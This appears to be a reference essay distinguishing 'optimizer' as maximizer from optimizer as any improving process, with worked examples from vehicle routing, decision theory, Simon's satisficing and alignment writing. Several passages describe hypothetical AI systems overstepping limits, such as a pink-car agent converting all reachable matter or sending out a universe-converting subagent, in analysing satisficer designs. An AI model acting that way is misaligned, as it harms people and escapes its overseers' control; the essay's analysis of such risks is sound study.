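# Optimizer as maximizer and optimizer as any process that improves outcomes

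## Two meanings of "optimizer"

An optimizer, broadly, is anything that selects for or produces outcomes that score well on some measure. The word has two meanings that are easily confused. In economics and the philosophy of choice, an optimizer picks the best available option. In engineering, machine learning and much writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), an optimizer is any process that improves outcomes by that measure, even if it moves in small steps or stops well short of the best. Several well-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous start from premises about what optimizers do, and it is often unclear which meaning the arguments require.

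Suppose a delivery firm runs a search program that finds a route plan 6 percent shorter than the one the dispatcher drew up by hand. The program optimized the routes in the sense of improving them, but nobody at the firm knows whether it optimized them in the sense of finding the shortest possible plan.

Google's routing software, OR-Tools, sometimes returns plans that are good but not optimal. Its documentation says the "best" routes are usually those with the least total distance or cost, but finding them can be impractical because there are so many possibilities. A single vehicle can visit three stops in six orders, and twenty stops in about 2.4 quintillion. For a large enough problem, any software could need years to find the optimum. OR-Tools has a status code for searches that run out of time, which counts the problem as successfully solved even though more time would have improved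 the plan.

*Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts exact methods with heuristics. Exact methods prove that a plan is optimal, or at least prove a bound on how much better any plan could be, but their computing time can grow sharply with the size of the problem. Heuristics find good plans in practical time without that guarantee. A typical heuristic is tabu search, which INFORMS's *When Optimization Meets Clickbait* traces to work by Glover in 1986. The program tries small changes to its current plan, such as swapping two stops, and moves to the best resulting plan even if it is worse than the current one. It keeps a list of recently visited plans so that it doesn't immediately return to them.

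The heuristic can beat the exact method on the firm's own measure. *Solving the capacitated vehicle routing problem with polygonal neighborhoods using a metaheuristic* (Birgin and Matos, 2026) compares a search heuristic with CPLEX, a commercial exact solver given an hour per problem. On 134 small and medium problems, CPLEX proved an optimum in 69, and the heuristic matched it every time. On the other 65, where CPLEX ran out of time, the heuristic tied 12 times and found a shorter plan 53 times, by 3.16 percent on average. On 318 larger problems, CPLEX proved an optimum in only 7, and the heuristic found a better plan in 299. Nobody has established whether those 299 plans are optimal. For the biggest problems they probably aren't, because in 27 of 30 cases with more than 100 customers, a five-hour run was still finding improvements after twenty minutes.

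The heuristic found a best plan in at least 69 of the smaller problems, though its method doesn't guarantee this and the proof came from another program. The heuristic only ever returns the shortest plan it has found, and CPLEX did the same when it reached its one-hour limit.

### Best of what, by what measure, on what information

Some vocabulary makes the difference exact. The *objective* is the function that scores options or outcomes; for the firm it might be total distance, with less counting as better. The *option set* contains everything among which the choice is made, here all the route plans that serve every customer. Write $A$ for the option set and $f$ for the objective, with higher scores better. The *argmax* is the set of options that no other option outscores:

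$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in A} f(a) = \{\, a \in A : f(a) \ge f(b) \text{ for every } b \in A \,\}$$

This is the standard textbook definition. Osborne adds in *Mathematical methods for economic theory* that a problem may have many maximizers but at most one maximum. For example, two different plans can share the same shortest distance. Osborne uses "maximizer" for the option itself, while AI writers use it for an agent or procedure that picks a member of the argmax. An *improver* is a process that moves from its current option to a better one, with no guarantee of reaching the best.

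Real choices also involve uncertainty, and the usual way to score an uncertain option is by its *expected utility*, the average of the values it may lead to, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, u(a, s)$$

Here $s$ is a way the world might turn out, $P(s)$ is its probability, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking option $a$ if $s$ is the case.

Say the firm is choosing between two plans. Plan A always takes 7 hours. Plan B crosses a bridge and takes 6 hours if the bridge is open and 10 if it is closed. The dispatcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the bridge is open, so plan B averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 hours. That makes plan B the better choice given what the dispatcher knew, even if the vans arrive to find the bridge closed. If the dispatcher had put the chance at 70 percent, plan B would average 7.2 hours and plan A would be better. Plan A is also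 better at 80 percent if the firm cares about the probability of finishing within eight hours.

The option set matters just as much. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for each possible situation. The firm could adopt a policy of phoning ahead, then taking plan B if the bridge is open and plan A if it is closed. This averages 6.2 hours, so neither of the original plans is still the best. Someone who calls an option "the best" therefore needs to say which options they compared, by what measure, and on what information, because changing any of these can change which option is best.

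Osborne shows that applying any increasing function to the final score leaves the argmax unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Applying one before averaging can change the argmax. If the firm dislikes long days so much that it gives each day a penalty equal to the cube of its hours, plan A's penalty is 343 and plan B's averages 372.8, so plan A wins, although a longer day is worse than a shorter one on either scale.

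Most loose talk about optimizing gets the option set wrong. Tabu search returns the best plan it visited, so it is a maximizer relative to those plans, but by that standard so is nearly everything that records its best attempt. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems said to have found the best prompt, policy or plan have mostly found the best candidate they could reach. Any stronger claim requires proof that the true optimum is reachable, that the reachable candidates are all the candidates, or that no unreachable candidate is better. For "maximizer" to mean anything, the option set has to be fixed before the search begins and without regard to where the search goes. How broad that set should be is still open to argument, because some plans are physically available to a firm but would take its computer a thousand years to find.

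### Optimal and maximal

A numerical objective always ranks the options completely because any two numbers can be compared, but a person's preferences may leave some options unranked. The economist Amartya Sen drew a distinction for such cases. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argues that the act of choosing matters partly because people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging the options. A theory of choice that recommends only the best option can't guide them if their judgments don't yet identify one.

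Write $x \succsim y$ for "x is at least as good as y" and $x \succ y$ for "x is strictly better than y". An option is *optimal* in a set $S$ if it is at least as good as every option there. It is *maximal* if no option there is strictly better:

$$B(S) = \{x \in S : x \succsim y \text{ for every } y \in S\}$$

$$M(S) = \{x \in S : \text{there is no } y \in S \text{ with } y \succ x\}$$

Gray's lecture slides on Sen, *Optimization and Maximization*, use the example of saving a human life and winning a sum of money. Suppose somebody judges these incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. If these are the only two options, neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. Both are still maximal, because no option is better than either of them. On Sen's account, it is not irrational to choose either one.

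If we add a slightly larger sum of money to the options, the smaller sum is no longer maximal, because the larger one is better. The larger sum isn't better than saving the life, so those two options are now maximal and there is still no optimal one. Incommensurability therefore differs from a tie, because if saving the life and the smaller sum were exactly equal in value, the larger sum would also be better than saving the life.

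Every optimal option is maximal, and if preferences rank every pair of options and an optimal option exists, every maximal option is also optimal. Sen's distinction therefore disappears for an agent with a single numerical objective. It matters for arguments about AI mainly because Sen and writers on AI use the words differently. Sen calls choosing a maximal option "maximization" and treats it as less demanding than optimization, while writers on AI mostly use "maximizer" as the strict term and "optimizer" as the loose one.

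The overnight search program does not meet Sen's weaker demand either. Knowing that a plan is maximal requires knowing that nothing in the whole option set beats it, and the program does not look at most of the plans. Sen relaxes the requirement that the options form a complete ranking, but the program already has a complete ranking because any two distances can be compared.

### Where each meaning is at home

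Economic theory uses the strict meaning. Osborne defines a *local* maximizer as an option that scores at least as high as every option within some small distance of it. If the function is flat around the lowest-scoring option in the whole set, even that option qualifies. Osborne says economists almost always want a *global* maximizer, which scores at least as high as every option in the set. The textbook consumer, for example, picks the bundle she most prefers of all those available. Philosophers of choice tend to use the strict meaning too. *We Are Optimizers* opens with the sale of a house, where an optimizer selects the best possible price and a *satisficer* stops searching once a price is good enough.

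People working on heuristic search routinely use "optimizer" in the loose sense. OR-Tools includes a method that accepts any change that lowers the value of the objective function until it reaches a local minimum, and people call this optimization. The method is the minimizing counterpart of Osborne's local maximizer. Another published search method is called the "gray wolf optimizer".

Developers train a neural network by *gradient descent*. They measure how the network's error would change if each of its internal numbers moved slightly, shift all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat. Programming libraries call the component that makes these shifts an "optimizer". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes training as an optimization in which the cost function is minimized, and calls a trained model that itself searches for good answers, for instance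 by planning, a *mesa-optimizer*. Taken literally, "minimized" is too strong, because gradient descent lowers the error, often enormously, without a proof that no other setting of the network would do better. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee that real training misses the intended objective to some extent, however well the developers specified it.

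Alignment writing, the literature on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, draws on both traditions. Much of it first appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose entry *Optimization*, last edited in May 2026 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, defines an optimization process as one that moves the world into states that would otherwise be improbable. A strong chess program fits this definition because anyone can predict that it will win, and it doesn't have to play the best possible move. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives its formal "Optimizer" an adjustable amount of power. The essay *Selection vs Control* also proposes dividing the notion, along a different line, but says it has no precise formal statement of the division. The same literature also often describes agents that take the action with the highest expected utility, and a reader can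 move from one usage to the other without any sign that the meaning has changed.

A LessWrong commenter did distinguish the two meanings, in a discussion of *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong from 5 March 2015. The commenter described maximizers as things that stop looking once they have a proof that they've found the best move. Somebody objected that maximizers act as soon as further analysis is worth less, in expectation, than carrying out the best plan so far. The commenter replied that this is right if the objective includes the resources spent on analysis, which makes it a special case, and that the objector was describing what people more often call an optimizer. The commenter's example was tabu search, which isn't guaranteed to find the best plan but finds a better one quickly. This is useful when packages have to be assigned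 to trucks that leave tomorrow morning and finding the perfect assignment would take five years.

The commenter also thought the distinction mattered for prediction. One can often work out what a best solution must look like without finding it, but it is much harder to say in advance what a night of tabu search will return. The commenter then partly took this back, because anyone can run tabu search many times and look at the results, while nobody may ever find the set of best solutions. Both observations seem right, and they matter for arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Such arguments have to predict behavior from a description, and "it takes the best option" supports many predictions.

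The objector maintained that thinking takes time and resources, which affects any agent whether or not its objective accounts for them. The commenter replied that a maximizer needn't be a general intelligence and that they had in mind something like CPLEX, an optimization solver. That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If thinking uses up resources, an agent that stops early may still be maximizing, but over ways of searching. Whether this makes every sensible satisficer a maximizer depends on what satisficing is.

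### The proxy and the dial

The firm's objective is often a stand-in for what the firm wants. The firm scores its plans by distance because distance is easy to compute, while its owners care about profit, punctual deliveries and drivers who don't quit. Distance is then a *proxy*, the score the search uses to compare plans, and the *true value* is what the people who set the score care about. A plan might be short because it sends vans down streets where they can't stop.

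A toy case strips this down to arithmetic. A dial takes whole numbers $x$ from 0 to 100, so the option set has 101 members. The proxy is the number on the dial:

$$U(x) = x$$

The true value follows the proxy up to 10 and then falls by 5 for every further step:

$$V(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 10 \\ 10 - 5(x - 10) & \text{if } x > 10 \end{cases}$$

The builder of the machine that turns the dial included $U$ in its instructions but not $V$. The case is small enough that we can work out by hand what any rule of choice would do.

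### When the difference is only verbal

Two people who argue over whether the overnight search program "really" optimized the routes may disagree only about what "optimized" means. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and their dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. In William James's classic example, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, even though they agree on where both were at each moment.

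Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. Another version is to replace the word with a new term for each meaning and see whether any disagreement remains. Here the new terms can be "maximizer" and "improver". Both parties to the routing dispute accept that the program found a shorter plan, that it didn't prove the plan was the shortest, and that another night's run might find a shorter one. Without the word "optimizer", they have nothing left to dispute. If everyone also agreed about how each AI system would behave, a dispute over which systems to call optimizers would likewise be only about the word.

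The distinction matters when an argument about risk has a premise that holds in only one sense of "optimizer". One such argument is that optimizers drive their proxy to its extreme, that systems trained by gradient descent are products of an optimizer and may be optimizers themselves, and that such systems will therefore drive their proxies to extremes. If "optimizer" means "maximizer" throughout, the first premise is close to true by definition, but the premise about training needs more evidence than the fact that a system was trained. If it means "improver" throughout, the first premise needs support, because a process that improves outcomes need not push its proxy to an extreme. The argument looks strongest when the meaning shifts between premises. Its conclusion could still be true, because an improver might go far enough to do the same damage, but somebody would have to show that.

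Chalmers mentions a less obvious case, merely verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. Two researchers may both say that powerful optimizers are dangerous, but one means an idealized agent that computes an argmax and the other means any search with enough computing power. They would then disagree about which systems to worry about and might not notice for years. The opposite mistake, also common in alignment discussions, is to conclude that the standard arguments rest on a confusion because no real planner computes an argmax. That objection applies only to arguments that need an argmax, and identifying them requires checking each argument premise by premise.

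The distinction between the two meanings matters especially for two arguments. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy that tracks the true value in the ordinary range stops tracking it at extreme scores. Does the damage require a system that chooses the highest-scoring option, or is choosing a very high-scoring one enough? *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Does it hold only for agents that take the best option, or also for agents that take one of many good ones? A satisficer, which settles for a good enough option, seems to escape both arguments, so it matters whether such a system tends to turn itself into a maximizer or build one. If it does, can anyone write a decision rule that pursues a goal without maximizing and that a capable agent would have no reason to abandon?

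## Settling for good enough, and whether it is maximizing under another name

The idea of a satisficer goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that under economic theory a rational person had to assign a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all those values consistently and, where outcomes were uncertain, give each one a probability. He saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

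In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can unfold in about $10^{24}$ legal ways. In two such positions, Simon looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if a reply spoiled it. This left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine in each position. A player who searches this way can choose a good move without knowing whether a better one exists.

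The boundary between good enough and not good enough is the *aspiration level*, a term Simon took from psychology. A man selling his house might regard any price from $15,000 up as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory, so that every outcome scores either 1 or 0. Simon suggested that the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they aren't, so the search tends to end with a satisfactory option. An obvious objection is that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon's first answer was that the two offers needn't arrive together. If the seller has to accept or refuse one before he sees the next, he never has to choose between them.

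In a sequel the following year, Simon shifted his focus from the person choosing to the environment in which they choose. He wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize".

### Two reasons to stop looking

A seller who stops looking early can behave exactly like a maximizer who accounts for the cost of looking. The economist Roy Radner's *Satisficing* (1975) describes a well-known case. Somebody draws values one at a time from a known probability distribution, pays the same amount for each draw, and wants to maximize, on average, the largest value seen minus the total cost. The best policy is to fix a number in advance and stop at the first draw that reaches it.

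Suppose a house gets one offer a week, every price between $140,000 and $240,000 is equally likely, and each week of waiting costs $500. If the seller already has an offer of $x$, one more week improves it on average by

$$\frac{(240{,}000 - x)^2}{2 \times 100{,}000}$$

This equals $500 when $x$ is $230,000. At that point the next offer has a one-in-ten chance of being higher, and a higher offer is better by $5,000 on average. The maximizing seller therefore accepts the first offer of at least $230,000, and so does a seller who calculates nothing and just thinks $230,000 is a good price.

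Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that these are still two different rules. The satisficer stops because the option in hand is good enough. The other seller, whom Schmidtz calls a subtle optimizer, stops because the expected gain from searching further no longer covers the cost. Even if they stop at the same point, they need different information. If waiting instead costs $2,000 a week, the subtle optimizer's price drops at once to $220,000, while the satisficer holds out for $230,000 until disappointment lowers the aspiration.

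Someone who settles for good enough may not be optimizing, even unknowingly, because working out the best time to stop searching takes information that may be unavailable or not worth gathering. Simon worked out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house when offers change from day to day. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect to get if the house doesn't sell that day and he sets the best price on every later day. To compute this, he needs almost complete information about the offers he will receive on all those days. Simon thought real sellers start high, watch what comes in, and adjust. Schmidtz makes the same point about toothpaste. Somebody could try one brand after another until further search isn't worth it, but knowing when to stop also takes information, and gathering it may not be worth the trouble.

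Someone can maximize over ways of searching, as the objector in the LessWrong discussion suggested, and then over ways of choosing a way of searching. Radner observes that this regress eventually reaches a level where it is no longer useful to assume that the agent searches optimally. Some part of the process then stops without a calculation that stopping is best. He adds that even fairly simple search problems can have a best policy that can't be expressed as an aspiration level, so the agreement in the house example depends on that example's assumptions.

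### Taking the worse option knowingly

So far satisficing is a way to cope with limited time and information. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a stronger version. In his example, as Schmidtz reports it, a seller may accept the first suitable offer even if he could wait a few days for a higher one without cost or risk. The seller may simply be modest in what he wants.

Schmidtz replies with a case in which the seller receives two offers at the same time, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and the seller prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by saying that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is a reason to take it, and there is no reason to prefer the smaller one. Slote answered that rational people often choose without a reason, as when somebody grabs one of several similar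 blouses from the closet. Schmidtz agrees that a person late for a train may sensibly pick a blouse on impulse, but he denies that this makes it rational to take one option after seeing that the other is clearly better.

Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing* (2015), defends satisficing but concedes most of this. He finds it extremely implausible that people have a general permission to choose any option above a fixed level just because it is above that level. Such a permission would let somebody pick the worse of two ice creams even when both have the same price and calories. A narrower permission, for cases where comparing options causes delay or anxiety, is easier to accept, but a defender of maximizing can accept it too. The seller who settles for less money also wants peace of mind, and selling early may best satisfy all her wants taken together.

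Tenenbaum's own defense starts from goals that are vague and take a long time to reach. For example, Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. One more second of singing never makes a noticeable difference to her fitness, so at any moment she can reasonably go on singing, but if she always does, she will never be ready to run. There is no last second of singing that still leaves her able to get ready, or none that she could identify. She therefore can't aim for the most singing that the marathon allows, only for enough singing and enough training. Tenenbaum holds that the same would be true of an agent with unlimited computing power.

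If Tenenbaum is right, satisficing is sometimes the correct rule, and its justification doesn't depend on maximizing. But he acknowledges that Mary's preferences aren't transitive, meaning that they can't be ranked in a consistent order, and critics may take that as a sign that her goals need revision. He also says that "enough" can't be a precise threshold of utility, so his argument doesn't apply to an AI system whose threshold is a number.

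A case that Schmidtz takes from John Pollock is a problem for the opposing view, that nobody should ever knowingly take less than the best. An immortal owns a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves so fast that waiting another day is always better. No day is best, so in the notation of the previous section, the argmax is empty. Whichever day he chooses, he knowingly passes up a better one, so if he followed that rule he would never drink the wine. Schmidtz thinks the immortal can rationally pick New Year's Eve, because he has no better alternative to picking some day or other.

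The objection about reasons concerns whether a choice is rational. It doesn't predict what a machine will do, since a program can take the first option that meets its threshold without any reason for preferring it. The objection applies to behavior only if the system can examine and replace its own rule.

### Four rules under one name

In writing on AI, "satisficer" can refer to at least four rules. Let $t$ be a threshold and $c$ a cap or target. The other symbols keep their meanings from the previous section.

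- (a) Examine the options in some order $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and take the first one with $f(a_i) \ge t$.
- (b) Accept any policy with $EU(a) \ge t$.
- (c) Choose a policy that maximizes $E[\min(u(a,s), c)]$, the expectation of utility capped at $c$.
- (d) Choose a policy that maximizes $P(u(a,s) \ge c)$, the probability of reaching the target.

When nothing is uncertain, rules (b), (c) and (d) are hard to tell apart. On the dial from the previous section, with the number on the dial as the objective and both $t$ and $c$ set at 10, all three permit the same 91 settings, from 10 to 100. Rule (a) returns one of these settings, depending on where the search begins.

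The rules can give different results under uncertainty. Armstrong (2011) uses rule (b) in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. In the post's example, utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9, so the agent is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has built ten. One commenter pointed out that this rule also accepts a gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, even though the agent will almost certainly end up with none. The commenter thought it more natural to cap the number of paperclips in each outcome before averaging, which is rule (c). The table gives the scores for this gamble and some others.

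| Option | Expected paperclips (rule b, threshold 9) | Average after capping at 9 (rule c) | Chance of at least 9 (rule d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 8, fails | 8 | 0 |
| 9 for certain | 9, passes | 9 | 1 |
| 20 for certain | 20, passes | 9 | 1 |
| 90% chance of 1,000, otherwise none | 900, passes | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$, otherwise none | 10, passes | $9 \times 10^{-100}$ | $10^{-100}$ |

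Under rule (c), the gamble is almost worthless, and nine certain paperclips get the highest possible score. The same is true under rule (d), but (d) gives no credit for near misses. Eight certain paperclips score zero because they fall short of the target, so if the only alternative were the gamble, an agent following (d) would take it.

Some of the disagreement in the comments on Armstrong's post arose because people were using different rules. One commenter said a satisficer would definitely take a guaranteed 20 paperclips over a 90 percent chance of an astronomical number. The reply was that both options pass the threshold, so the satisficer is indifferent and needs a tie-breaker. The commenter's claim is true of (c) and (d), and the reply is true of (b).

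### A cap on the goal puts no cap on the effort

Rules (c) and (d) are maximizing rules. Each scores every policy and picks one with the highest score, and the cap changes only what the rule scores. Another commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* explained this for (d). If a new utility equals 1 when the old one exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, the supposed satisficer is exactly a maximizer of the new utility. Schmidtz had already distinguished moderation, which is about how much a person wants, from satisficing, which is about how they go about getting it. A person can pursue modest wants as thoroughly as an optimizer would, or satisfice while determined to be a millionaire by thirty.

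The difference matters because a system with a small goal can still make a very large effort. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes an AI asked to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But a plan with a 0.9999 probability of at least one pink car still has higher expected utility than a plan with a probability of 0.999. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars made success very slightly more likely, that plan would have the highest expected utility. The entry gives a sufficient condition for this kind of runaway. If for every prospect there is a better one that takes one more unit of energy, the agent will use all the energy there is.

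The same thing happens on the dial if it can slip. Say that it stays where the machine put it half the time, slips down one notch a quarter of the time, two notches an eighth of the time, and so on. If the machine sets the dial at $x$, where $x$ is at least 10, the chance that it ends at 10 or above is

$$1 - 2^{-(x-9)}$$

The chance of reaching 10 is one half with the dial at 10 and above 0.9995 with it at 20, and it keeps rising with every notch. A machine that maximizes this chance therefore turns the dial all the way to 100.

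This depends on extra effort always helping a little. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could fail. The plan most likely to produce one pink car might then be to buy a can of paint. The limit on effort would come from the opposition, not from the 0-or-1 objective, and it would disappear if the system became strong enough that opposition no longer lowered its chances.

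### What a threshold leaves open

Rule (b) avoids this pressure. Arbital considers an AI that may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 on the pink-car scale. Such an AI can paint the car and stop, but it may also choose a policy with a probability of 0.99999999, since that meets the threshold too. On the slipping dial, every setting from 14 to 100 gives at least a 0.95 chance of ending at 10 or above, and the rule doesn't rank any of these 87 settings above another.

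Armstrong made this his main complaint in his short 2015 post on undefined behavior. He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. Besides simply pressing the button, the agent could turn itself into a machine devoted to pressing it, or send out a subagent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press it. It could also write a giant Harry Potter fanfic, force people on Reddit to devise creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best one. All of these meet the threshold. The rule doesn't limit a satisficer to the minimum required, although people picture it behaving that way, so Armstrong concluded that designers have to deliberately add any restraint they want.

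Simon noticed a milder form of the problem sixty years earlier. If a chess player stops at the first forced mate he finds, we can't predict which mate he will choose, because we have no theory of the order in which he examines moves. The seller's case is easier because the buyers set the order. Rule (a) is therefore predictable once we specify the search, and how safe its choice is depends on the search as much as on the threshold. A machine that tries the dial upwards from 0 stops at 10, the best setting by the true value, while a machine that starts from 100 stops there immediately, at the worst setting.

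The obvious ways to fix satisficing tend to bring maximizing back. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a commenter remarked that people usually want satisfaction quickly, and someone replied that this describes a maximizer of speed. A rule that breaks ties by least energy or least side effect also picks an extreme, but of a different quantity. That might be much safer, but the safety would then depend on the measure of energy or side effects instead of on the threshold.

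Another idea is to require that expected utility never fall below the threshold later. The agent can also satisfy this requirement perversely, by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reaches the threshold, so that no bad news can lower its expectation.

A commenter argued that people care about hundreds of things, and that a satisficer with thresholds for a good share of them would find it hard to ruin the rest. This argument has some merit, but a plan can meet thresholds on averages even if every possible outcome falls short on one of the goals. Suppose an agent must expect at least 9 paperclips and at least 9 staples. A coin toss that yields 20 paperclips and no staples on heads, and 20 staples and no paperclips on tails, meets both thresholds with an average of 10 each, but it always leaves one of them at zero. Simon's version would reject the toss because it gives every goal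 its own aspiration level and requires every possible outcome to meet all of them.

### Describing any behavior as maximizing

A common reply is that the choice of rule hardly matters, because every coherent agent maximizes some utility function. In one sense everything does, even a machine that always sets the dial to 37. The machine perfectly maximizes a function that gives 37 a score of 1 and every other setting 0.

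In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. We can describe this agent as maximizing utility, even though its preferences look circular, if we say that it values a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. Each trade was then worth a penny to it. Bales concludes that if nothing constrains the utility function, learning that an AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out any behavior.

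Satisficers are easy to redescribe in the same way. For rule (b), we can score each policy by its expected utility or the threshold, whichever is lower. If any policies pass, they tie for the highest score, and the satisficer picks one of them. But this score isn't an expected utility of paperclips. With a threshold of 9, the rule accepts 9 certain paperclips and rejects 8. If we replace each of these with a coin toss between that number and 100 paperclips, the averages are 54.5 and 54, so both pass and the rule has no preference between them. No utility function on numbers of paperclips gives that pattern, because one that ranks 9 above 8 must also rank the first coin toss above the second. To present this agent as an expected utility maximizer, we have to include something besides paperclips in its outcomes, such as the act of choosing.

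Saying that an agent's behavior can be described as maximizing is different from saying that the agent has a procedure that compares options and picks the best. Bales separates these claims and says that for prediction it doesn't matter which holds. That seems right if the description covers how the agent would act in every situation, but a description fitted to past behavior doesn't. The score for the machine that likes 37 is based only on watching the machine, so we can't use that score to predict what it would do with a dial that stopped at 30. If we know that a procedure compares all the settings and takes the highest, we can predict its choice on a dial it has never turned.

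Any set of choices can be redescribed as maximizing some utility function, so nobody can show from an agent's choices alone that it isn't a maximizer unless they first limit what it could value. For the same reason, "it maximizes some utility function" isn't enough to support an argument about risk. Such arguments need an agent that maximizes something in particular, usually a proxy that people wrote down or a far-reaching goal about the world. A function that assigns the highest value to whatever the agent did gives no reason to expect either.

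### How far arguments from exploitation reach

A more serious form of the claim about coherent agents rests on the theorem that an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two prospects. *Transitivity* means that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. *Continuity* means that if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. *Independence* means that if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third prospect. Rule (b) broke this last condition with its coin tosses.

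The usual argument that an AI would meet these conditions is that an agent that violates one can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss, and that developers will work hard to make capable systems that avoid such losses. Bales thinks the argument fails as it stands.

The first problem is continuity, because nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some outcome, a penny to avoid a 0.01 percent risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. That may be foolish, but the agent avoids a risk each time it pays.

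Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every possible exploitation. A company board of three can vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, though no member has circular preferences, and companies with such boards do well in ruthless markets. A weakness does no harm unless somebody is able and willing to exploit it. People who exploit others mostly use force, false information or better knowledge of the market, and consistent preferences protect against none of these. Full consistency is also hard to compute, because exact expected utility calculations become intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. An AI that designs its successor may even object to making the successor's preferences consistent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must drop one of those preferences. If it drops the preference for C over A, it may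 pay to get A instead of C, even though its designer preferred C.

He ends with the weaker conclusion that pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximizers, especially in situations that they face often and in which somebody is likely to exploit them. How close the approximation will be is an open question.

Rule (b) limits how much an agent can lose to exploitation. Suppose a seller's agent has a threshold of $180,000 and holds an offer of $210,000, and a trickster proposes to swap it for one of $200,000. Both offers meet the threshold, so the rule permits the swap. The trickster can repeat this with offers of $190,000 and then $180,000. The owner has then lost $30,000 but can't lose more, because the agent won't go below the threshold its designer chose. The designer could also prevent this loss by instructing the agent never to trade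 an offer for a worse one. Any swap the agent made would then improve what it holds, but it still wouldn't have to search for the best offer on the market.

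## Improving step by step, and optimization as a matter of degree

Arbital's *Other-izing* defines a *meliorizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, as an agent that has a current policy and replaces it only with one of higher expected utility. The seller's agent behaves in much the same way when its designer forbids it to trade an offer for a worse one.

The definition doesn't specify where new policies come from. A meliorizer that is never offered an alternative keeps its first policy forever. If there are finitely many policies and each is proposed at some point, the meliorizer ends with a best one, because it switches to the best policy when that is proposed (unless it already holds an equally good one) and never switches to a worse one. How far a meliorizer improves therefore depends on what supplies the proposals. One proposal could even be to become a maximizer.

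Tabu search is not a meliorizer with respect to its current plan, because it sometimes moves to a worse one. Its record of the best plan so far does behave like a meliorizer, since it changes only when the search finds a better plan.

### Hill climbing, gradient descent and natural selection

A hill-climbing program compares its current option with the neighboring ones, moves to the best neighbor if it scores higher, and otherwise stops. For example, nine options in a row might have scores 2, 5, 7, 4, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 8. A climber that starts at the left end goes from 2 to 5 to 7 and stops, because both neighbors of 7 are lower. One that starts at the 3 in the middle reaches 12. Every move raises the score, so the climber can't return to an earlier option, and on a finite set it must eventually stop at a local maximizer, though not necessarily at the option with the highest score.

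Restarting from random points helps. Five of the nine starting points lead to 12, so the chance that five random starts all miss it is $(4/9)^5$, under 2 percent. But we can calculate that only because we have the whole list, and a program that checks only neighbors can't determine that 12 is the highest value.

In gradient descent, if $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers, $L$ for its error on the training data, $\nabla L$ for the slope of that error and $\eta$ for the step size, each step is

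$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

When the slope changes smoothly and the steps are short enough, every step lowers the error until the slope reaches zero. Longer steps can raise the error. With $L(\theta) = \theta^2$, a step size of 0.1 multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8 at each step, so $\theta$ shrinks towards the minimum at zero. A step size of 1.1 multiplies it by −1.2, so the error grows without limit. Even short steps can end where the error is still high, because the slope is zero at every local minimum and on any flat stretch.

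Developers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of data, which makes the method "stochastic" and means that a single step can raise the overall error. *Selection vs Control* notes that performance can drop sharply for a while before it improves again. So the standard optimizer in machine learning isn't strictly a meliorizer.

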